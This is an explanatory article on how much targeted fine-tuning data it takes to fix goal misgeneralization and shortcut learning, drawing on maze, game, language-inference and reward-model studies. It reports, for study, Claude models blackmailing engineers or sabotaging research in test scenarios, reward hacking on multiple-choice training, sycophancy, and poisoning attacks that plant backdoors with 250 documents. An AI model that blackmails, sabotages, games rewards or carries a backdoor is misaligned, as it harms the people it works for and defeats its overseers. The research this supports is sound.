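# How much targeted training data it takes to patch a discovered misgeneralization

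## What a misgeneralization is and what it means to patch one

A misgeneralization occurs when a machine-learning model behaves correctly on its training data but competently does the wrong thing on new cases, because it learned a different rule from the one its developers intended. Developers usually try to patch the failure by training the model further on cases like the one that exposed it. How many cases they need depends on what the model originally learned and on what they count as a patch.

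*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a toy case that contains all the parts of the problem. A simulated mouse moves through a maze and earns a point for reaching the cheese. In nearly all its training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, and the mouse becomes good at getting there. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse still finds its way to the corner and ignores the cheese.

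The developers wanted the mouse to learn "go to the cheese", which is the intended rule. "Go to the corner" is a proxy rule, a different rule that gives the same answers as the intended one on most training cases. Both rules earn the same reward when the cheese is in the corner. A distinguishing example is a training case on which the two rules call for different behaviour, such as a maze with the cheese elsewhere. The failure region is the set of all inputs on which the misgeneralization shows, including those nobody has found. Here it is roughly every maze whose cheese lies away from the corner, except those where the mouse runs into the cheese on its way to the corner.

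The formal definition in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' paper accounts for this. A maze is non-distinguishing if every policy (a complete way of acting) that is best under the proxy goal is also best under the true goal. It is distinguishing, by a margin *C*, if at least one policy that is best under the proxy goal scores more than *C* below the maximum under the true goal. Because one such policy is enough, a particular mouse may follow the proxy rule through a distinguishing maze, pick up the cheese by luck and receive no correction. A count of distinguishing examples can therefore overstate how much correction the model gets.

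### Why training leaves the rule open

A few terms help explain how the mouse ends up with the wrong rule. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers. The training loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples, and training changes the parameters in small steps to lower it. In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a reward instead of being given the desired output, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Fine-tuning is further training that follows a longer course of training, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data. The training distribution is the mixture of cases that training draws from, including how often each kind occurs.

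Loss and reward are ordinarily averages over that mixture, so rare mistakes have little effect on them. Suppose one maze in a thousand is distinguishing and the score for each maze runs from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then scores at most 0.001 below the best possible average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let α be the share of distinguishing mazes in training, and let ε be the distance from the best possible average at which training may stop. If α is no larger than ε, some policy is good enough to pass training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment. The theorem does not establish that training will find such a policy.

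The rule that training finds depends on the model's inductive bias, which is the tendency of its architecture and training method to arrive at some solutions more readily than others. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) expect models to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy rests on simpler features or brings reward more often along the way. The rule also depends partly on chance, because the parameters start at random values.

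The same problem in image classifiers has an older name, shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. It also describes a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the X-ray, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. In their own experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with stars always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations instead of the shapes, and did no better than guessing once the shapes moved.

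At least three rules fit that training set: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set drawn from the same distribution cannot distinguish between them, however large it is. Only data that break the correlation between these features can, and breaking one correlation may not break the others. For example, varying the size of the shapes rules out the pixel-count rule but not the location rule. A batch of new examples meant as a patch may therefore rule out one proxy and still fit another.

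The intended rule is not always obvious. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of runs, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. This is a misgeneralization if the developers wanted the agent to seek lines, but correct behaviour if they wanted it to seek yellow things, and the training data fit both rules. Someone has to state the intended rule before anyone can collect examples that enforce it.

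### Failures of goal and failures of capability

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure on unfamiliar input: goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills but uses them toward the wrong end, and capability failure, in which the skills break down. They trained an agent in CoinRun, a simple video game, on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the enemies, jumped the obstacles and ran to the far right, usually without getting the coin. If the agent had died on the way or got stuck against a wall, that would have been a capability failure.

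Langosco and colleagues also quantify the distinction. They compare how probable a path through an environment would be if it came from an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it came from a mechanism with no goal. In a small grid, a path that led reliably to the place where the goal used to be was rated goal-directed with probability 0.9999. The path of a policy that had memorised one route and wandered when started elsewhere scored 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so in practice people judge by looking at the agent's behaviour.

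*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed that partner smoothly through the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, doing far worse than random movement would have.

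Their definition extends beyond reinforcement learning. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only when the model is capable of the intended task, meaning that it can be tuned to do the task well in that setting quickly, compared with learning it from scratch. They would count a failure that resisted all brief fine-tuning as one of capability. Since the definition already requires a misgeneralization to be fairly easy to fix, the finding that a little data fixes one is less surprising than it sounds, at least for the setting where the fine-tuning takes place.

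A language model's own text can show that it has the right skill but the wrong goal. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on multiple-choice arithmetic problems in which the correct answer was always option A, then shuffled the options. One model, Qwen2.5-3B, correctly worked out that one juice box cost 2 dollars more than another, but it answered A when 2 was option D. An automated judge found sound reasoning followed by a wrong choice on about 66% of this model's test answers, compared with 6% after training with shuffled options. Since the reasoning in these cases was already sound, more arithmetic training would have been the wrong remedy.

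In all these cases the feedback during training was correct. In specification gaming, by contrast, the reward itself favours behaviour the developers do not want, so more examples scored by it would only reinforce that behaviour. A patch needs correct feedback on the rare cases where the rules diverge. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this feedback is available, but concede that real reward functions may be wrong in those cases.

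### Three levels of success

A patch is further training on targeted data, meant to remove a known misgeneralization. Suppose the mouse's developers patch it with a few hundred mazes in which the cheese lies somewhere along the top wall. The weakest test of the patch is whether the mouse now finds the cheese in those same mazes, which is success on trained cases. A stronger test is whether it finds the cheese in new mazes where the cheese also lies along the top wall. Inputs that share a form like this make up a variant family, so this is success within the family. The strongest test is whether it finds cheese in positions unlike any in the patch data, such as the middle of the maze or a dead end. This is success on new families, and only this kind of success is evidence about the failure region as a whole.

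The lower two levels have a precedent in research on repairing neural networks. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) separates a repair set, which the method guarantees to fix completely, from a generalization set of similar inputs, where success is measured by the gain in accuracy over the unrepaired network. It also uses a drawdown set of dissimilar inputs to measure what the repair has damaged. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022) distinguishes failures that users have reported from similar failures that nobody has observed, and requires a repair to handle both while preserving accuracy elsewhere. Both distinctions depend on which inputs count as similar. Developers decide where one family ends and the next begins, and if they count close variants as separate families, success within a family can look like success on new ones.

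An experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows the gap between the levels in practice. They took their models that had a habit of choosing option A and trained them for 200 more steps on problems with shuffled options. About three quarters of those problems were distinguishing examples, a far higher share than most patches could include. Some models recovered on unseen arithmetic problems. In Llama 3.2-3B, cases where the reasoning reached the right number but the choice was still wrong fell below 1%. Yet on 50 general-knowledge and science questions, two of that model's training runs still chose A 76% and 72% of the time. After the biased training, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, recommended a career in killing people in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. After the repair, it still recommended that career in 70% of samples when it was option A. Fifty questions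 and a single prompt are a limited test of how far the habit spreads, but these effects are large enough that a more precise test isn't needed to see them.

Work on agents trained in stages suggests one reason for such residue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to seek an object of one shape and colour and then retrained them on a second object. Preferences for the first object's features persisted, even when the second object shared none of them. The retraining never penalised the old preference, so it was not a patch. But a patch doesn't penalise the proxy rule on new families either, so the result is still informative about them.

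At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, whether a repair counted as successful depended on the level chosen. Its models had sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research in fictional test scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried the obvious patch, training on about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens (word fragments), in which an assistant declines a very similar temptation. This reduced misbehaviour on the test scenarios only from 22% to 15%. Adding ethical reasoning to the responses reduced it to about 3%, and 85 million tokens of such data reduced it to about 1%. This direct training brought no corresponding improvement on a broader audit that did not resemble the patch data. Kutasov and colleagues then trained on 3 million tokens of quite different data, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. This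 worked as well as the larger set on the original scenarios and better on the audit.

The repair took 85 million tokens or 3 million, depending on the level and kind of data, and in some cases no tested amount of the scenario-like data was enough. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar fading with distance in another type of training. Documents about aligned or misaligned AI shifted behaviour close to the training material, but the difference disappeared on tests further away.

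### Stating the dose

Even with the level fixed, a single number does not describe the amount of targeted data, or dose. Five hundred distinguishing examples make up 10% of a fine-tuning set of 5,000 but 0.01% of a set of five million, so their weight in the average loss differs a thousandfold. A developer can also reach 10% of the smaller set with a tenth as many distinct examples, by showing fifty examples ten times each.

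Research on attacks provides evidence that the number of training examples matters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 malicious documents compromised language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to a similar degree. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the malicious documents were a much smaller share of its data. But the attack installs a backdoor, a behaviour set off by a trigger in the input. Because a backdoor is designed as an exception to the model's usual behaviour, the number of documents needed to install one doesn't show how much data it takes to change a general rule.

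Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and measured how many facts a model could recall. In a model with 70 million parameters, recall stayed near zero when biographies made up 20% of the mix, even after each one had appeared about 3,000 times. Recall began to climb once the biographies' share passed roughly 30%. They argue that a model with limited capacity uses it where it lowers the average loss most, and that below some share, storing the biographies lowers the loss less than using that capacity for web text.

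The two results are probably compatible. Every poisoned document repeats the same simple backdoor behaviour, whereas a model has to store each of the 320,000 biographies separately. A patch could resemble either case, depending on whether its examples teach one rule or a long list of special cases, and developers seldom know beforehand which. If they report both the number of distinct examples and their share of the training mix, others can at least compare the results with a training run of a very different size. For small game-playing agents, for example, shares of roughly 1% to 10% have been enough.

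## Finding out why the model fails before collecting data

More training data won't help if the examples target a proxy rule the model isn't using, or if the model cannot learn the intended rule. Developers can check for both problems before they collect much data. They first reproduce the failure and guess which proxy rule the model is using. They then test the guess on pairs of inputs that differ only in the suspected feature, and check that the labels or rewards are correct in the failure region. After that, a short fine-tuning trial indicates whether more data is likely to work.

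### Reproducing the failure and guessing the rule

A handful of bad outputs may come from chance, a badly written prompt or a mistake in the answer key. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White et al., 2026) describes a system from Fastino Labs that automates the repair of small language models already in use. The system groups failures by type and sets aside those that training cannot fix, such as ambiguous inputs. For each remaining group, it writes new inputs meant to trigger the same failure and runs the model on them. For example, if long inputs seem to be the problem, it takes short inputs that the model got right and lengthens them until the model fails. The inputs that cause failures can then go into the training data for the patch.

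Fastino tested the system on synthetic usage logs with increasing amounts of noise. Retraining on everything in the logs lowered performance by up to 43 points, while the system preserved or improved performance in all seven scenarios. Fastino designed both the system and the test, and the baseline did no filtering, so the result is mainly a reason not to train on failures that nobody has examined.

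The places where a failure is concentrated often suggest its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated its models' increasing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which made the training for that personality a likely cause.

Kutasov and colleagues had less evidence when they investigated the blackmail in Anthropic's test scenarios. They considered three explanations: their behavioural training had accidentally rewarded it, it was a side effect of training on other skills, or their safety training had a gap and the model fell back on how AIs behave in its pretraining text, including science fiction. They now favour the third explanation. Nearly all of the safety data was chats without tools, whereas the test scenarios gave the model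 tools. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Misbehaviour also kept falling during reinforcement learning, which is hard to explain if that training was the cause. They also note that better safety data reduced the failure, but this is weaker evidence because good data might help whatever the cause.

### Testing the guess on matched pairs

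Two versions of a story that differ only in the AI's name form a matched pair. If the model behaves differently on the two versions, its behaviour depends on the feature that differs.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used matched pairs to study preference models, which predict people's choice between two answers and often supply the reward when developers train a chatbot. They suspected that length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness swayed these models. For each pair, a language model rewrote an answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Because both answers in the pair had been rewritten, side effects of rewriting were less likely to explain a difference in score. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

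The human judgements matter because a model's preference for a feature isn't always a mistake. The tested reward models favored lists, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, so the models' preferences for those features are much better candidates for proxy rules.

Even a clear change in behaviour can have several explanations. In OpenAI's example, a model learns from documents that an automated grader prefers one way of writing loops in code. If the model starts writing loops that way, it may be aiming to satisfy the grader, it may have inferred that users want the same thing, or the documents may have made that style more prominent. OpenAI therefore gives the grader and another authority, such as the user, opposite preferences, so that the explanations predict different outputs.

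Writing good pairs for every conceivable feature takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to run an easier statistical screen first. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) built such a screen for text classifiers and tried it on natural language inference. In this task, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Models trained on this task are known to rely on surface cues, such as treating a "not" in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction.

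UNMASK starts with a language model that reads training examples without their labels and proposes such cues, each written as a line of code that is true or false for any input. Out of 625 proposals, Ravuru and Srivastava kept ten that were reliably associated with one label in the data. An association in the data doesn't show that the classifier uses the cue, however. The screen therefore looks at training examples where the cue is present but the correct label is a different one. These are distinguishing examples that the data already contain. For the "not" cue, it compares two rates:

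- *r*(present): how often the classifier answers "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains a negation but the correct answer is something else.
- *r*(absent): how often it answers "contradiction" on comparison examples without a negation.

A cue passes if *r*(present) is significantly higher than *r*(absent) in a one-sided two-proportion test (*p* < 0.01).

All ten cues passed the screen for both classifiers tested, BERT and RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava then used a language model to edit examples so that the cue disappeared but the correct answer stayed the same. They counted a cue as used by the classifier if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant. Nine cues met this standard for BERT and six for RoBERTa. When they repeated the procedure on film reviews, eight cues based on words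 like "excellent" and "terrible" passed the screen, but none met the standard. It is therefore worth testing a cue that passes the screen on edited examples before writing a patch for it.

The pairs can also miss a shortcut. One cue failed for both classifiers: "always", "all" or "every" in the premise together with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the classifiers don't use it. But there were probably too few pairs to tell, since only 27 usable ones remained for that cue, and its average effect of 7.4 points was larger than that of two cues that passed for BERT. The method also can't detect shortcuts that don't fit in a line of code, such as a topic or a style of writing.

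### Checking the labels and rewards

In the goblin case, the problem was the reward. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without creature words, and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. The company removed that reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then the habit of using them had also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, where this reward had never applied.

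Bharadwaj and colleagues found a subtler fault in human labels when they examined 2,500 examples from their reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used lists, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, close to even, yet the trained models favoured jargon far more than people did on the matched pairs. A slight bias in the labels may be enough for a model to learn a proxy rule, so checking a few labels may not reveal the problem.

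An automated check can fail on the same cases as the model. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting training transcripts for the blackmail patch with their preference model, which worked even less well than using a language model instructed to look for the specific misbehaviour. They think the preference model, like Claude itself, was a poor judge of proper behaviour in these scenarios. Someone with an independent understanding of the intended rule therefore has to check at least some of the labels.

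Sometimes there is no small set of bad examples to remove. One method for finding such examples measures how a model's internal activity shifts during a stage of training, then ranks training examples by how closely each one matches that shift. In its original use, removing the 30,000 highest-ranked examples eliminated 63% of an unwanted behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applied the method to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong, and found no reduction even after removing 60,000 examples. The cause may have been spread thinly across the data, or the method may have missed the examples responsible. Either way, the developers would have to add examples that penalise sycophancy, since they have found nothing useful to delete.

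### A small trial of fine-tuning

Once the labels are right, developers can find out by experiment whether the model lacks data or ability. The standard version of this experiment comes from *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019). At the time, researchers were publishing many challenge datasets, which are collections of inputs designed to make language-processing models fail. It was often unclear whether a failure exposed a weakness in the model or a gap in its training data.

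Liu and colleagues took a trained model and measured its score on its original test set and on a challenge set. They fine-tuned it on up to 1,000 challenge examples, stopping when its score on separate data from the original task had stopped improving. Then they measured both scores again. They distinguished three outcomes:

1. The gap between the two scores closes and the original score holds. The model could learn these cases all along, and its training data probably lacked them.
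2. Neither score changes. The weakness probably lies in the model.
3. The original score falls, whether or not the challenge score improves. The challenge data conflict with the original data in some way, for instance because one set contains a giveaway that the other lacks.

They applied the test to five challenge sets for natural language inference and one for reading comprehension, Adversarial SQuAD. The table gives their results for one model on each task.

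| Challenge set | What makes it hard | Effect on the gap | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Over 90% closed with 100 examples | Held |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Over 90% closed with 100 examples | Held |
| Spelling errors | Misspelt words | Little change | Held |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little change | Held |
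| Numerical reasoning | Comparisons of quantities | Closed with 100 examples | Fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | Over 60% closed with 400 examples | Fell |

A hundred examples amounted to less than 0.03% of the original training data. That count is a best case, because Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates (the size of each training step) and reported the one that did best on the challenge set. Every word-overlap example also contains the same added phrase, so the model may have learned only to disregard that phrase, in which case the fix worked only within one family of variants. The length-mismatch result is weak evidence either way, since the model's gap there started at only 2.5 points.

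Liu and colleagues found that the numerical result looked too good because three crude rules get 82% of that dataset right. The rules are to answer "neutral" if the hypothesis contains "more than" or "less than", "implied" if only the premise does, and "contradiction" if neither does. A model can learn these rules from 100 examples without learning any arithmetic, and they work badly on ordinary sentences. In Adversarial SQuAD, the model could similarly learn to ignore the last sentence of the passage.

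The test is unrelated to inoculation prompting, despite the similar name. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where developers have to train on data that contain bad behaviour. The developers add an instruction to each training prompt that explicitly asks for that behaviour, such as writing code that passes only the given test, and leave the instruction out when the model is in use. The model then picks up less of the bad behaviour, but the method doesn't diagnose an existing failure.

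Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) showed in *Diversify Your Datasets* that even a good result on the original test can mislead. They fine-tuned BERT on a more varied numerical dataset of their own, and after about 10,000 examples it did well on new sentences from that dataset. By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, this meant that BERT's original training data had lacked such cases. But when Rozen and colleagues trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on the same sentence templates with numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have levelled off.

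One study concludes that its model has an inherent weakness and mostly memorised pairs of numbers. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because a training set limited to twenty numbers does little to make a model learn arithmetic. The narrow data could be the cause instead.

### The same test on newer models

Language-model researchers now commonly measure performance on both the target cases and the original task. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on examples in which the answer with the suspect feature was the worse one. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, while scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. This matches the first outcome in Liu and colleagues' scheme. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before the patch, the models had on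 average favored lists about as much as people did and flattery somewhat less, so the patch moved them away from human preferences. The matched-pair results were already a reason to leave both features out of the patch.

Atreja and colleagues' system accepts a retrained model only if the model does better on the failures and gets no more than two previously correct test cases wrong.

*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) adds harder tests of what fine-tuning teaches language models that look for security flaws in code. It compares results on unpaired code with results on paired code, altered code and other datasets, because a model that had learned only surface patterns could do well on unpaired code and badly on the rest. Models trained on unpaired code did better on other datasets than models trained on pairs. Pairs that are useful for diagnosis may therefore not be the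 best training data, although the other datasets could contain the same shortcuts as the unpaired code.

### Deciding what to do next

More data should work if a small trial closes most of the gap without lowering the original score, and the model also improves on at least one variant family that wasn't in the trial data. How quickly the gap closes depends partly on how easily the model can read the relevant feature (its extractability), so slow early progress doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

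If the trial changes nothing, developers should check for problems with the trial before blaming the model. It may have used too few examples. Liu and colleagues stopped at 1,000, whereas BERT needed about 10,000 to do well on Rozen and colleagues' numerical data. Poor examples can also make a trial fail. The transcripts used to train Claude barely reduced its misbehaviour until they included ethical reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues' dataset of ethical advice included a final step that rewrote the responses to a higher standard, and leaving out that step raised the misbehaviour rate from about 1% to 19%.

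When better examples and different training settings also fail, the cause is more likely to be a real limit of the model. Atreja and colleagues give the example of a model with 3 billion parameters that cannot memorise enough facts. Their system then lowers its target and stops. A developer who needs the behaviour would have to use a more capable model or give the model outside help, such as a calculator for arithmetic.

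The challenge set is too narrow when a few crude rules solve it, when nearly all its examples have the same label, or when training on it damages the original task. In these cases, developers need to change the examples before adding more. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (2026) offers one way to find what is missing. It breaks a training goal into small subgoals and uses a language model to score how well each example supports each of them. Low scores show which subgoals the data barely cover. On a financial summarising task, training on data filtered this way raised the average score from an automated judge from 3.77 to 4.12 out of 5, and adding new examples written for the goal raised it to 4.20. The gain is modest, but developers can run this check before they pay for any training.

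## How many distinguishing examples small models have needed

Once a small trial suggests that more data will help, developers have to estimate how much. The cleanest evidence comes from simple games and artificial classification tasks, where researchers can set the exact share of distinguishing examples and train a new model at each setting. Some models learned the intended rule with no distinguishing examples, some needed about one in ten training examples to be distinguishing, and some didn't learn the rule at any share tried.

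Most of these experiments included the distinguishing examples from the start of training. A patch is applied later, when the model already follows the proxy rule, and Brown and Young's agents kept their old preferences through a second round of training. The amounts below may therefore understate how much data a patch needs.

### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues varied how often the coin in CoinRun appeared at a random place instead of at the far right. When the coin was randomly placed in 2% of training levels, the agent was far less likely to run past it to the end of the level, and higher shares reduced the failure further. Their agents trained on 100,000 levels by default, so 2% is about 2,000 levels. They didn't test any share between zero and 2%, so a smaller one might also have worked.

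An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by checking how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin. Even the agent that had never seen a misplaced coin in training missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, so it may already have been slightly attracted to coins. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost no difference between visible and invisible coins. Any initial attraction was therefore small or specific to the first set-up.

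Shah and colleagues varied where the coin appeared instead of how often it moved. When they spread coins evenly over the last 20% of each level, in steps of 10% of the level's length, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. Roughly two thirds of the training levels therefore had a coin short of the end, which is a much larger share than 2% but covers a much narrower range of positions.

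Varying the cheese's position within a narrow range worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around one corner and enlarged the region step by step. As the region grew, the agent did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Yet even in a region four squares wide, only one of the sixteen squares is the corner, so most of the training mazes already had the cheese somewhere else.

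The difference may come from how much reward an agent loses by following the proxy rule. A mouse that heads for the corner ends up close enough to find the cheese with a short search, so "search near the corner" fits every training maze. An agent that jumps over a coin and runs to the end wall gets no reward unless it turns back. Neither group tested this explanation.

Developers can sometimes supply distinguishing situations without building new levels. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned reward for apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Its training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of them. In 200-step games, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and so collected fewer apples. Training on 100-step games gave it experience without monsters, and it then behaved almost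 exactly like an agent trained on 200-step games.

### How a proxy rule passes training

Under Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse that follows the proxy rule can pass training when the share α of distinguishing mazes is no larger than the tolerance ε. If 1% of training mazes are distinguishing and the return (the total reward from one maze) lies between 0 and 1, such a mouse falls at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 short of the best average, so it passes whenever ε is at least 0.01. The theorem also implies that if a share β of the mazes met after deployment are distinguishing by a margin *C*, some such mouse falls more than β*C* short of the best average there. With β = 1 and *C* = 0.8, a policy within 0.01 of the best average in training can lose more than 0.8 per maze after deployment.

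The share of distinguishing mazes needed depends on how much the proxy rule loses in each one, so a share above ε isn't always enough. If the rule loses ℓ in each distinguishing maze, its average shortfall is αℓ, and training rules it out only if α is larger than ε/ℓ. With ε = 0.01 and ℓ = 0.2, more than 5% of mazes must be distinguishing, five times the share needed when each mistake loses the full point. Smaller losses therefore require more examples, which fits the maze with cheese near the corner. Nobody knows ε beforehand, so the formula is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

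Longer training should make ε smaller, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether this helps. In one of their games, when 0.1% of the mazes were distinguishing, the failure gradually faded as they trained beyond the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares, longer training had diminishing returns. Even after 1.5 billion steps, the agent did not perform as well as agents trained for 200 million steps with most of the methods that search for rare failures.

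### Thresholds in three maze games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the threshold in three games. They trained agents on fixed mixtures of mazes, varying the share of distinguishing mazes from 0.001% to 10%, and tested the agents only on distinguishing mazes.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
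| Keys and Chests | Open chests, each of which uses up a key | Collect keys as well as chests | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish, which usually holds the cheese | About 1% |

The tenfold difference may be partly because a mistake loses more reward in the mouse game than in Keys and Chests. Touching the dish ends the game, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish can no longer get the cheese. In Keys and Chests, an agent that collects too many keys mostly loses time. Rewards in these games shrink by 0.1% per step, so a 50-step detour lowers the value of the next chest by only about 5%, provided the agent still reaches it before the game ends.

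The doses in the two games differ far more in number of examples than in share. If each of the 256 parallel games received a new maze every 128 steps, an agent in the corner game saw about 1.6 million mazes during training, and a 10% share was roughly 156,000 distinguishing mazes. That share is five times the 2% that worked in CoinRun, but the number of distinct levels is nearly eighty times CoinRun's 2,000. However, the CoinRun agent could revisit its levels, so the number of levels understates how many corrections it received.

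The nominal doses are also slightly higher than the number of useful examples. In about 7% of the corner game's supposedly distinguishing mazes, walls block the mouse from reaching the cheese. Every policy scores zero in such a maze, so training on it gives no signal about which goal to pursue.

Overall scores can hide uneven improvement. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one wall layout in the corner game, moved the cheese through 122 positions, and mapped where each agent succeeded. As the share of distinguishing mazes rose, the agents succeeded in more positions but still failed in some. At intermediate shares, an agent may therefore go to the cheese in some positions and to the corner in others, so it would be too simple to say that it has either the intended rule or the proxy rule.

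They also confined the cheese in the distinguishing mazes to a region near the corner, much as Langosco and colleagues had done. Training on a fixed mixture failed for every size of region, so there were probably too few of these mazes for their variety to matter.

Their most useful variation changed how visible the proxy was. The mouse observes the maze as a stack of grids, with one for the walls, one for its own position, one for the cheese and six identical ones for the dish. When they cut the dish to a single grid, training on a fixed mixture became fairly robust even with small shares of distinguishing mazes. Adding more dish grids made the failure much more likely. The extra grids held no new information, so the amount of distinguishing data needed depends on how easily the network can pick up each cue as well as on what the cues reveal.

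### Two kinds of counterexample

It is hard to control every cue in a game. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) used a much simpler task in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*. A small network reads a sequence of ten numbers and answers yes or no. The intended feature is one of four patterns, such as two equal numbers side by side. The proxy feature, whichever pattern is used, is the number 2 appearing anywhere in the sequence. Half of the 200,000 basic training examples have both features and the answer yes, and the other half have neither feature and the answer no, so the network could answer all of them correctly using either feature alone.

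Two kinds of distinguishing example can separate the rules:

- A proxy-only example contains a 2 but not the intended pattern, and the answer is no.
- An intended-only example contains the intended pattern but no 2, and the answer is yes.

Jha and colleagues added between 0 and 100,000 of each of the two kinds of distinguishing example, using every combination of ten amounts of each. They trained 1,191 models, covering four intended patterns and usually three random starts for each combination. They tested each model separately on the two kinds of distinguishing example and on sequences with both features or neither.

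Each kind of example mainly improved accuracy on cases of the same kind. In a regression across all the models, having more proxy-only examples was associated with higher accuracy on proxy-only cases (a coefficient of 0.37 on standardised data), but not significantly with accuracy on intended-only cases (0.03). Having more intended-only examples was associated with higher accuracy on intended-only cases (0.46) and slightly lower accuracy on proxy-only cases (−0.14).

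The models initially answered yes if a sequence contained a 2 and no otherwise. As Jha and colleagues added up to about 2,000 intended-only examples, or 1% of the training data, accuracy rose on intended-only cases but stayed flat or fell on sequences with neither feature. This is what would happen if the models had started answering yes when there was no 2, whether or not the intended pattern was there. They had moved to a new proxy rule, and a developer who tested only cases like the added ones would have counted it as a success. When more examples were added, accuracy rose on all four kinds of case together, which no rule based only on the 2 can achieve.

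Proxy-only examples led to a different partial repair. For the two hardest patterns, models became perfect on three of the four kinds of case but never did well on the intended-only ones. Jha and colleagues think these models had begun to check for the intended pattern in sequences with a 2, but still followed the old proxy rule and answered no whenever there was no 2.

The number of proxy-only examples needed depended heavily on the intended pattern. When the pattern was a 1 anywhere in the sequence, models learned it even with 10,000 sequences containing both features for every proxy-only one, or ten proxy-only examples in all. When the pattern was two equal neighbours, even as many proxy-only sequences as sequences with both features were generally not enough. These models stopped relying on the 2 but did not use the intended pattern properly. They seemed to learn it only when there were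 also very many intended-only examples.

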